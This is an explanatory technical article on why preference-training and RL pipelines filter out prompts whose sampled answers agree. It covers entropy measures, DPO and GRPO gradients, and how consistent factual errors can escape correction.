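# Low-entropy prompts excluded from preference training data

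## What is a low-entropy prompt, and what does preference training need from it?

A low-entropy prompt is a question or instruction to which a language model gives nearly the same answer every time. If a current chatbot is asked for the capital of France a hundred times, it will say Paris every time, whereas a hundred requests for a short poem about a goldfish will produce a hundred different poems. In preference training, developers take several answers to one prompt, judge which are better, and adjust the model to make the better ones more likely. This only works if the answers differ, so many developers drop prompts whose answers all agree. Dropping the question about France does no harm, because the model already answers it correctly. But a model can be just as consistent when it is wrong, and dropping the prompt then removes a chance to correct it.

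### How a model learns to answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it choose unlikely tokens more often. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy.

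The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. After pretraining alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and fragments of unrelated web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same Llama model, answered in two sentences and stopped. The process that turns the first kind of model into the second is called post-training.

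Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers token by token. SFT does not depend on what the model would have said on its own, so training on a correct answer makes that answer more likely even if the model has never produced it.

Preference training uses comparisons between whole answers. Developers sample two or more answers to a prompt, and a person or another AI model picks the better one. This yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The method is popular because judging two answers is much easier than writing a good one. "Chosen" means only that the answer was judged better than the rejected one. As Lambert points out in the same book, every answer in a comparison may be right, or every one wrong, and the model can still learn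 from a sound judgment between them. Judging is harder when two answers say the same thing. Some rating forms let the rater mark a tie. Others have an even number of grades and no middle, so the rater must prefer one answer, and when the two are nearly identical that preference is probably little better than random.

Developers use the pairs in two main ways. The older one is to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Its training ties the gap between two scores to the probability that a judge would prefer the first answer:

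P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The policy then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This is the original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the earlier model as a reference.

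A program can grade some tasks without preference judgments, by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running the tests on a piece of code. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, credits the Tülu 3 project with the name and DeepSeek R1 with popularizing the method.

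One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives about +1.7 and −0.6. The result is called the answer's advantage, and it determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and how strongly. Lambert describes the effect as the model becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero.

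Full pipelines use these methods in sequence. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open model Tülu 3 and its successor, OLMo 3, were both trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. DPO and RLVR use different judges, but both learn from differences between answers to the same prompt.

Uniform answers are mostly a problem in on-policy data, where the answers are sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy answers come from elsewhere. For part of the OLMo 3 preference data, for example, the developers took the chosen answers from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected ones from a far smaller model in the same family, Qwen3-0.6B. The answers of two such unequal models will often differ, even on a prompt where repeated samples from either model would be much the same. Lambert considers on-policy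 data particularly important for effective RLHF.

### What entropy measures

Entropy is a number for how spread out a probability distribution is. For each possible answer, multiply its probability p by the natural logarithm of p, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p ln p

A model that gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.056. If it splits evenly between the two, the entropy is 0.69, and if it always gives the same answer, zero. There is no agreed cut-off for calling a prompt low-entropy, but a 99-to-1 split would qualify under any sensible one.

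Choosing which outcomes the probabilities should cover is harder. Entropy over tokens is the easiest to compute, since the model already outputs token probabilities, but it can understate or overstate how much the answers differ in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) gives the example of a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib. A model sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is incorrect. Written as full sentences, these answers would share nearly every token, so the average entropy per token would be low even though the answers contradict each other. Conversely, entropy over the first token may be high only because the model could begin the same answer with "Paris" or "It's".

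One can also compute entropy over wordings, counting each distinct string as a separate answer, or over meanings, counting all strings that make the same claim as one answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which the two values differ widely. A hypothetical model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.94 over wordings but only 0.33 over meanings, because the first two answers count as one answer with 90% of the probability.

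Kuhn and colleagues call this entropy over meanings semantic entropy. To estimate it, they sample several answers and use a smaller language model to test whether the answers in each pair imply each other in the context of the question. They group answers that do into clusters, then compute the entropy over the clusters. The grouping takes judgment, as Farquhar and colleagues show with a case in which some sampled answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. Their method put the two dates in separate clusters and so registered uncertainty, though most readers would have seen one answer at two levels of detail.

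Reward variance is another separate quantity, because it measures how much the scores vary, not the answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model what the protein STARD10 does. The model answered in one sample that it regulates the cell's internal skeleton, and in another that it regulates the recombination of genes in meiosis. According to the reference answer, it is a lipid transfer protein. The two answers have different meanings, but a checker that gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong would give both of them 0. A group of such answers has high semantic entropy but no reward variance, so it provides no learning signal for GRPO.

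Answers with the same meaning can also earn different rewards. "Portugal" and "Fado is the national music of Portugal" give the same answer to the same question, but a reward model that favors full sentences will score the second higher. That difference gives preference training a usable signal, but only about style. Low entropy is therefore distinct from zero variance, where all answers earn the same reward, and a prompt can have either one without the other. Uniformity of meaning is what matters for correcting errors, because a pair of answers that differ only in phrasing can teach the model better phrasing but won't change the claim they share.

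### Uniform and wrong

Models repeat false claims with great confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models from five families 22,267 factual questions and singled out the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. One error of the kind they describe is the claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, a novel by John le Carré. The mistake is understandable, since both men wrote British spy novels in the same years.

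High probability on a single run is not quite the same thing as uniformity across runs. Huang and colleagues therefore drew ten more answers to each of the questions that post-trained models had got confidently wrong, and in 68.4% of cases the same false name came back. It is reasonable, then, to imagine a policy that answers "Ian Fleming" every time. Its place among the other possibilities looks like this:

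| | Most frequent answer is right | Most frequent answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniform answers** | "Paris", every time. Nothing needs correcting. | "Ian Fleming", every time. The samples contain no better answer to prefer. |
| **Varied answers** | Mostly "KRAS G12C", sometimes "KRAS G12D". Comparison can strengthen the right answer. | A different function for STARD10 in each sample. Comparison can help if a right or better answer turns up among them. |

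A filter that measures only how far the answers agree cannot distinguish the two cells in the top row, so it will remove both "Paris" and "Ian Fleming". Measuring agreement more accurately does not help. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy catches arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but is unsuited to consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data. Telling the two cells apart requires information from outside the samples, such as a reference answer or a judge who knows the subject.

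A reward checker with the right answer on file would mark all eight "Ian Fleming" answers wrong. Under GRPO, eight equal scores produce eight advantages of zero, so marking them wrong still changes nothing. A human rater who knows the novel, asked to compare two answers that both name Fleming, can only choose the one that reads better or declare a tie.

Unlike facts, much of what developers care about in a model's behaviour has no reference answer, and there the same difficulty takes a slightly different form. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) study the values that models express by asking them questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They sample five answers to each question and have GPT-4o classify each answer's stance towards the topic as support, neutral or oppose. They define a model's value on a topic as the average of these classifications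 over many questions, so a model that regularly argues for closing the borders has an anti-immigration value.

Suppose a policy defends immigration in every sample, but its developer wants an even-handed account of the debate. "Wrong" here can only mean "other than the developer intended", and people will disagree about whether the developer's intention is the right standard. The samples also agree less closely than in the Fleming case, because they share a stance but not necessarily an argument. One answer may cite labour shortages and another the rights of refugees. Neither argument implies the other, so semantic entropy could be high even though the stance never changes. No program can check such an answer against a key, which rules out RLVR in its usual form. A preference pair drawn from this policy contains two defences of immigration, so the rater's choice may reward clearer prose or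 better evidence without affecting the stance.

In both cases, the model's own samples don't include the alternative that preference training would need to favour. That alternative might still come from an SFT demonstration, another model's answer, a very rare sample that differs, or a side effect of training on other prompts. Without one of these, it is hard to see how a behaviour that never varies would be corrected.

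## Where do training pipelines drop prompts with uniform answers?

A typical post-training pipeline can drop a prompt at five points if the model always gives the same answer, such as wrongly naming Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. Few of the filters at these points target uniform answers as such. Developers mostly use them to remove unreliable comparisons or save computing time, and the filters measure different things.

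| Point in the pipeline | What developers measure | Can the prompt return? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicate answers, or requiring distinct ones | Text, or diversity as a judge model rates it | Often, because the system can sample again |
| Leaving out ties | Quality, as a rater perceives it | Only if someone collects new answers |
| Requiring a minimum score gap | Reward | Only if developers rebuild the pairs with a later model |
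| Filtering by pass rate before reinforcement learning | Correctness, or a rubric score | Usually not within that training run |
| Discarding groups during reinforcement learning | Correctness or reward | Usually, when the software draws it again |

Semantic entropy is not among the usual tests.

### Building preference pairs

The simplest filter deletes exact repeats from the sampled answers. If only one answer is left, there is nothing to compare it with. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates preference data automatically and requires five unique answers to each prompt. The paper specifies no test of meaning, so five paraphrases of the Fleming answer would probably count as five candidates. A judge model ranks the candidates with the help of tools such as web search, and the best and worst become the pair. Another model then rates the pair for quality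 and diversity. If the rating falls below a threshold, the system rewrites its instructions to draw out better and more varied answers, and repeats the process until a pair passes. For a prompt whose answers never change, that could go on forever, so a working version presumably needs a limit on attempts and would drop the prompt on reaching it.

Human raters can also cause a prompt to be dropped by calling a tie. Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. As Lambert explains, developers reduced each rating to a binary label before training the reward model, so even the faintest preference between two Fleming answers would have counted as much as a strong one. When raters can choose a tie, neither answer can be labeled the winner, and the easy option is to leave the pair out. Scoring each answer separately has the same problem. The developers of the UltraFeedback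 dataset, for example, paired the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one, which is impossible when all the ratings are equal.

Ties reflect perceived quality, so dropping them also removes prompts whose answers differ but seem equally good to the rater. There is little public information on how many prompts this removes. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

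A minimum score gap is stricter than a tie rule because it also removes pairs with a narrow winner. The Chinese developer 01.AI applied one twice, according to its *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024). To train a reward model, it had people score answers on qualities such as correctness and code style, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and excluded the pair if the scores were too close. It then sampled new answers from the SFT model at several temperatures, scored them with that reward model, and again kept the best and worst only if the gap was large enough. The second gap was meant to limit the effect of the reward model's errors, which matter most when two scores are close. The report doesn't give the size of the gap or the number of prompts that failed it.

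Two "Ian Fleming" answers would usually fail such a test, though they could pass if the reward model strongly favors full sentences. A prompt that fails may still yield a usable pair in a later round. 01.AI, for example, then ran two rounds of online training, in which it sampled 16 answers per prompt from the latest model and formed new pairs.

There is evidence that models learn little from pairs of answers with close scores. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 answers per prompt and trained models on pairs from different parts of the score distribution. When the paired answers scored two standard deviations above and below the mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate, corrected for answer length, of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. When they scored two and one standard deviations above the mean, the rate was 34.63%. But the researchers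 calculated the standard deviation separately for each prompt, so a prompt stayed in the data however close together its scores were. The experiment therefore supports choosing answers with distant scores for a given prompt, but it does not test whether to drop prompts with a narrow range of scores. Requiring a fixed score gap excludes such prompts, as does selecting by preference variance, a measure of how strongly preferences differ across a prompt's answers.

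### Filtering before reinforcement learning

Before RLVR, many developers have a model attempt every prompt several times and keep only the prompts it gets right on some attempts but not all. This can remove most of the data. The *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a small model for text, images, audio and video, describes sampling four answers to each prompt and keeping the prompt only if the answers' rewards differed. This removed 74% of the mathematics prompts, 70% of the video prompts, 58% of the multimodal prompts and 44% of the image-text prompts. The developers estimate that it saved about 2,700 GPU hours. In *LongZero* (2026), a model writes questions about long documents and then tries to answer them. *LongZero* discards a question if the first few answers are all right or all wrong. This left 13.1% of the questions for Qwen3-8B and 17.7% for a smaller Qwen3 model.

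Unlike these two rules, some others treat "Paris" and "Ian Fleming" differently. For the 7B version of OLMo 3 Think, the Allen Institute for AI sampled eight answers to each prompt from the model it was about to train and removed prompts with a pass rate above 62.5% (six or more right answers). It set no general lower limit, so a prompt with eight wrong answers could stay. For one portion of the chat data, however, the institute had a different model answer each prompt eight times, measured how closely the answers matched a reference, and removed the prompts with the highest and lowest averages, the lowest because they seemed noisy or too hard. It also halved several families of mathematics and logic tasks on which the model did especially badly. For the 32B version, it started from the data already filtered for the 7B model, so the larger model's prompts depended on a smaller model's answers.

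*When Should a VLM Look?* (2026), a paper on models that process images, reports the reverse priority. The developers removed every prompt with no correct answer in eight samples, kept those with one to seven, and kept a random half of those with eight. This cut the pool from 25,700 prompts to 16,000. Under this rule, the Fleming question would always be removed, while the Paris question would have an even chance of staying. In the earlier, supervised stage, the developers had instead favored agreement, removing examples when repeated attempts at a question gave different final answers.

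A pipeline may also drop a prompt whose answers receive different scores. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) describes a visual task in which each answer is scored from 0 to 1 by how much the region it selects overlaps with the correct one. The developers discard a prompt if no answer reaches a set overlap, even when the scores vary widely, because they don't want the model to learn from differences among wrong answers. *AgentOmnia* (2026), by contrast, keeps prompts with pass rates from 0% to 80% and pairs each one with a worked solution, so even a prompt the model always fails comes with a correct example.

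Some developers filter prompts without running the policy. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) measured pass rates with other models and dropped the problems that weak models always solved and those that strong models never solved, since the latter may be impossible. Such a filter could keep a question that the policy always gets wrong, if a stronger model can answer it, and could also drop a question on which the policy's answers vary.

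Pass-rate filters are now also used on prompts without a reference answer. *VeriGraph* (2026), on agents that analyze data, describes taking eight samples per prompt and keeping prompts with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.8, or one to six passes. For open-ended tasks, an answer passes if a judge model's score on a rubric is high enough. *QUBRIC* (2026) also uses rubrics, with a narrower range of 20% to 50%. Whether these filters drop prompts with uniform answers depends on what the rubric covers. If it rewards clear writing, the filter can keep a prompt even though every answer takes the same stance.

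A filter that runs once, before training, can go out of date as the model changes. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) reports a two-stage method that selects prompts using past results and then checks them again. Most of the prompts that passed the first stage but failed the second were relatively easy, and the paper concludes that past results are not a reliable guide. One remedy is to delay some of the filtering. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) filtered half its data with the model from before reinforcement learning, and the rest with later versions as training went on. This allows the remaining prompts to be tested on a more current model, but it does not restore prompts that an earlier version has already excluded.

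### Discarding groups during reinforcement learning

The best-known filter in this stage comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It samples G answers to each prompt, with G set to 16 in the main experiments, and keeps the group only if

0 < number of correct answers < G

The software samples answers to each prompt, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing until it has a batch of 512 usable prompts. The developers call this dynamic sampling. They introduced it because the number of prompts with all-correct answers kept growing during training. Those prompts contribute no gradient, so without the filter, batches would contain fewer and fewer useful prompts and the updates would become noisier.

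The condition in *DAPO* counts correct answers rather than comparing rewards. *DAPO* also subtracts points from overlong answers, so 16 correct answers of different lengths could earn different rewards, but the rule as written would still discard them. It would also discard 16 wrong answers that each named a different novelist. The Allen Institute's version for OLMo 3 instead removes a group when all its rewards are identical, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. For open-ended chat, the reward is a judge model's score between 0 and 1, so nearly identical answers could get slightly different scores, and the filter would then keep them.

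Ordinary GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, but it keeps the group in the batch. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates from Llama-3.1-8B's results on 215,608 mathematics problems that, with eight answers per prompt, 44% of groups would be all right or all wrong. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports zero reward variance at 58.77% of training steps in an ordinary GRPO run on another mathematics dataset, with the share rising from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. At those steps, the model was affected only by the penalty for moving away from its starting point. Many developers now leave that penalty out, so these groups have no effect at all. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a training tool in its TRL library, gives the penalty a default weight of zero.

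Nothing pushes the model towards le Carré on the Fleming question, whether its group is absent or has zero weight. The choice affects the other prompts, which take the empty places in the batch if the developers use a filter. A pipeline can also use both methods. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training models to write database queries, describes drawing 12 candidate prompts for every place in the batch and keeping only groups whose rewards vary. If places are still empty, the software fills them with groups of zero weight. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) treats the filter as an optional addition to GRPO, and for a 1.5-billion-parameter model reports an average accuracy of 71.2% without it and 70.6% with it.

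Pipelines can usually sample a discarded prompt again later. The *DAPO* algorithm draws every batch from the same dataset and keeps no list of rejected prompts. *ReNCE* (2026), however, permanently removes prompts that the model answers correctly more than 80% of the time, though prompts that it always fails may be sampled again. Sampling a prompt again helps only if the model's answers have changed. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) points out that prompts the model comes to consistently solve or consistently fail in effect disappear from training. Still, it may be that few prompts are excluded completely. In that study, the hardest prompts passed the filter an average of 2.14 times per training run, compared with 5.26 times for easy ones.

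Whether a filter removes mostly right or wrong answers depends on how hard the prompts are for the model. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) examines a filter that favors prompts with a predicted success rate near one half. On difficult mathematics problems with an average predicted success rate of 39% for Qwen3-1.7B, the filter cut the share of all-wrong groups from 45% to 30%, while the share of all-right groups rose slightly, from 17% to 19%. When the average was above one half, the filter removed mainly all-right groups. *DAPO* reports growth in prompts with perfect accuracy, which fits this pattern. As a model masters its training set, a filter removes more correct answers, and consistent errors make up a smaller share of what it discards.

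### What developers disclose and log

Many developers describe these filters in their technical reports, and some give the share of prompts removed. The TRL library also logs frac_reward_zero_std during training, which is the fraction of samples in groups whose rewards are all identical. According to *Training Metrics*, the documentation for verl-omni, a library for training image generators and similar models, that software logs the equivalent figure at each step. The documentation treats a value that stays above 0.5 as a sign that rewards have stopped varying or that the tasks are badly matched to the model's ability. The run in *EP-GRPO* was above that threshold from the start.

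Reinforcement learning pipelines do count the prompts they drop, but the totals don't show which prompts are missing or why. Hugging Face explains a zero spread as a lack of diversity in which "all answers are correct or incorrect", and puts both cases into one number. A developer who sees a value of 0.4 cannot tell how much of it comes from uniformly correct answers like "Paris" and how much from uniformly wrong ones like "Ian Fleming". The percentages for OmniFysics-Nano-V2 also combine right and wrong answers, and the curve in *DAPO* tracks only the prompts with perfect accuracy.

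Finding a consistent error afterwards requires a record of the prompt, the answers and their scores, which does not always exist. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* shows that its hardest prompts still produced some updates, but it could not show whether the answers in those updates contained anything useful, because the training run had not stored the text.

Less is public about how preference pairs are built. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* mentions a gap but doesn't give its size. If a rater at a data company marks a tie, it may never reach the developer's statistics, so it is fairer to say that prompts are dropped "silently" at this stage.

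### Gaps in the reward model's training data

Filters on preference pairs also affect the reward model, which learns only from the comparisons in its training data. Hugging Face notes that these typically compare answers to the same question. If the filters remove every Fleming pair, no comparison trains the reward model to score "John le Carré" above "Ian Fleming". It will still score both answers, but by extrapolating from other prompts.

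A reward model can extrapolate correctly to prompts missing from its preference data. 01.AI's reward model started from a pretrained model and first trained on public preference data, so it may already have contained the novel's authorship, or have learned from other questions that accurate answers score higher. It may also have learned that longer or more confident answers score higher. What it learned hardly matters while the policy always answers Fleming, because there is no other answer to score, but it does matter once the policy produces a le Carré answer and could learn from it.

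Suppose the reward model gives the right answer 1.2 points and the Fleming answer 1.0. By the formula for preference probabilities, a lead of 0.2 means that a judge would prefer the right answer only 55% of the time. A developer who requires a gap of 0.5 will discard the pair, even though the policy needed that contrast. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* describes a procedure with this structure, in which one gap filter shaped the reward model's training data and a second used the reward model's scores. The risk of losing useful pairs this way is inferred from how reward models learn, and 01.AI reports no measurement of it. The risk was probably smaller than in the Fleming example, because the people who scored the answers saw samples from several stages of SFT, which would agree less often than samples from a single model.

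RLVR avoids this problem when a program can compare the answer with a reference. The first le Carré answer would get full reward regardless of what earlier comparisons had left out, but only if the pass-rate filter had kept the question in the pool.

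## Why do uniform answers give almost no training signal?

If a developer removed every filter and trained a model on the Fleming question along with everything else, the model would probably still answer "Ian Fleming" afterwards, because that prompt would hardly change it. Training adjusts a model's parameters by following a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change improves the objective fastest, and how fast. When the answers to a prompt agree, its gradient is usually zero or close to it, whether the training method is DPO, GRPO or an older form of reinforcement learning.

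### Identical answers in DPO

DPO increases a margin, which measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer compared with that of the rejected one. If π is a probability under the current policy and π₀ the same probability under the frozen reference copy, the margin is

m = β [ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

where β is a constant that the developer sets. The loss on the pair is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m), the same function that turns a score gap into a preference probability in a reward model. Differentiating the loss gives the update, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out in an equivalent form:

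update = β × σ(−m) × [∇ln π(chosen) − ∇ln π(rejected)]

The symbol ∇ means "the gradient of", and σ(−m) is a weight. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that every pair starts with a margin of zero, and so a weight of 1/2, and that the weight falls as the margin grows. The bracket contains one gradient for each answer. If the two answers are the same text, their gradients cancel, so the weight of 1/2 multiplies zero. The margin cannot change either, because any change to the policy affects both answers equally. The loss on this pair therefore stays at ln 2, about 0.69, throughout training.

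When the preferred and rejected answers make the same claim in different words, their contributions to the update cancel only in part. Each token's probability depends only on the text before it, so the tokens before the first difference cancel exactly. "Ian Fleming wrote it" and "Ian Fleming wrote the novel" both begin with the name, so the update from this pair depends only on the endings. In "The author is Ian Fleming" and "It was Ian Fleming", the name comes after the first difference. Training then raises the name's probability in one answer and lowers it in the other, and these effects partly offset each other.

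A rater who has to choose between two nearly identical answers adds mostly noise. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the weight in the average DPO gradient as the judge's probability of preferring the first answer minus the probability implied by the policy's own margin. The implied probability is 50% for every pair at the start of training. If the judge has no real preference, the judge's probability is also 50%, so the average update is zero. Each individual label still pushes the policy toward one wording or the other with a weight of 1/2, and these pushes cancel only over many labels.

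### Equal rewards in GRPO

In GRPO the texts don't have to match for the signal to disappear, since equal rewards already make every advantage zero. The group's standard deviation is then zero too, so the formula in *BV-Blend* (2026) adds a small constant δ to it to prevent division by zero. For any shared reward c, each advantage is

(c − c) / (0 + δ) = 0

*ExTra* (2026) shows that when every advantage is zero, the reward-driven part of the GRPO objective is also zero, whatever the parameters are, because GRPO multiplies each answer's change in probability by its advantage. The only term left is the optional penalty for moving away from the reference model, which grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

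A single right answer changes this abruptly. If one answer in eight is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 5.3, compared with a maximum of 8 when four answers are right and 0 when none are. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards this total is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards and limits the size of the gradient. A group with one right answer can therefore have about two thirds of the greatest possible signal. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that with such rewards GRPO amounts to a contrast between right and wrong answers, so an all-wrong group gives no signal because it has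 no right answers to contrast with the wrong ones.

### The average update when the right answer is rare

A policy that seems uniform may still have a small probability of answering correctly. A model with only two possible answers is enough to calculate how strongly training would push the policy toward the right answer on average, given unlimited samples.

A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each option. A function called the softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. With two options, only the difference between the logits matters. Let z be the logit of "John le Carré" minus the logit of "Ian Fleming". The probability of the right answer is then

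p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the expected reward is simply p. Its gradient in z is

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

If a model gives the right answer with probability p, the reinforcement learning gradient with respect to that answer's logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, about 25 times smaller. SFT on the right answer instead maximizes ln p, whose gradient is 1 − p, or 0.99 at p = 0.01. That is 100 times the reinforcement learning gradient for the same model and prompt.

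The first formula includes the factor p because reinforcement learning can strengthen an answer only when the model produces it. In SFT the developer supplies the answer, so the factor drops out. The relationship also holds for more than two answers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for any model with right-or-wrong rewards, the gradient of the log-probability of success is the expected-reward gradient divided by p.

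GRPO falls between the two. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the algorithm maximize roughly the arcsine of the square root of p instead of p. In the two-answer model, the gradient then becomes the square root of p(1 − p).

| Probability of the right answer | Expected reward | GRPO, idealized | SFT on the right answer |
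|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

The values in the GRPO column hold for very large groups. With eight answers per group and p = 0.01, most groups contribute exactly zero and a few contribute a lot.

The gap is even wider in training time, because a small gradient slows the growth of p, which keeps the gradient small. If z moves at a rate equal to the gradient, raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 108 units of time with the expected-reward gradient and 5.6 with SFT. Starting from 0.0001, it takes about 10,000 units with the expected-reward gradient and about 10 with SFT.

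*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests this gap by training an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet dataset, where the right label is known and both kinds of training are possible. Plain reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right label, made no meaningful progress from a low initial success rate, even with a very large number of samples per image. Training directly on the labels improved the classifier steadily. The paper's own method, which gives rare successes more weight, came close to direct training with enough samples, so part of the difficulty is that ordinary reinforcement learning gives rare successes too little weight. But the method still makes no update on an image when every sampled label is wrong. Davis and Recht argue more generally that no variant of policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO, can make progress if neither the model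 nor the developer can produce a right answer.

### Learned critics and absolute rewards

GRPO gives every answer in an all-wrong group zero advantage because it compares the answers only with one another. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, compares each answer with the prediction of a critic, a second network that learns how much reward to expect. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that when a reward comes only at the end of an answer, both methods estimate the same quantity, the average reward for the prompt. GRPO estimates it from the current group, while PPO uses the critic, which has also learned from other prompts.

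A critic can therefore be wrong about a prompt, and its error creates a signal. If it predicts 0.3 for the Fleming question, each of eight wrong answers gets an advantage of −0.3, and training makes "Ian Fleming" less likely. The push is tiny, however. In the two-answer model with p = 0.01, lowering the probability of Fleming moves z by only 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 per wrong answer. A right answer would move it by 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives

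0.99 × 0.003 + 0.01 × 0.693 = 0.0099

This is the same p(1 − p) as before, and the total would be the same whatever the critic predicted. The critic spreads some of the signal onto the wrong answers without increasing the average. As it learns that this prompt always gets zero reward, its prediction falls toward zero and the signal from the wrong answers disappears.

Absolute rewards have a similar effect. If a wrong answer earns −1 and training subtracts no average, all eight answers in an all-wrong group get negative advantages. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems using only their wrong answers. Both models improved, often as much as with PPO or GRPO. But the training used wrong answers from all prompts, including those the model sometimes got right,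 so the result doesn't show that all-wrong groups are useful on their own.

Zhu and colleagues' analysis of the gradient suggests why uniform errors would be harder to correct. Penalizing a token raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose the policy gives Fleming a probability of 98%, Len Deighton (another British spy novelist) 1.5%, and le Carré 0.5%. If each name is one token, penalizing Fleming raises Deighton's logit three times as fast as le Carré's. The penalty carries no information about which alternative is right, so the alternatives the model already ranks higher gain more. They describe this effect as refining the model's existing knowledge, which works well when the second most likely answer is correct.

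The penalty also has less effect on tokens the model is confident in. According to *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025), the gradient from a token is roughly proportional to 1 minus its probability, so a token at 99% contributes about a fiftieth as much as one at 50%. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) says that penalizing such confident tokens may damage the model's command of language without correcting the faulty reasoning. Some newer methods, such as RL-ZVP (described in *EP-GRPO*), use token entropy to construct a nonzero advantage for groups with equal rewards, but they are still limited to the answers the model gave.

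### The bound on the gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the problem is general. For any prompt, with rewards between −1 and 1,

size of the expected gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × s^(2/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's possible answers, L is the length of an answer in tokens, and γ is the most that a small change in the parameters can affect the logits. As s approaches zero, so does the gradient.

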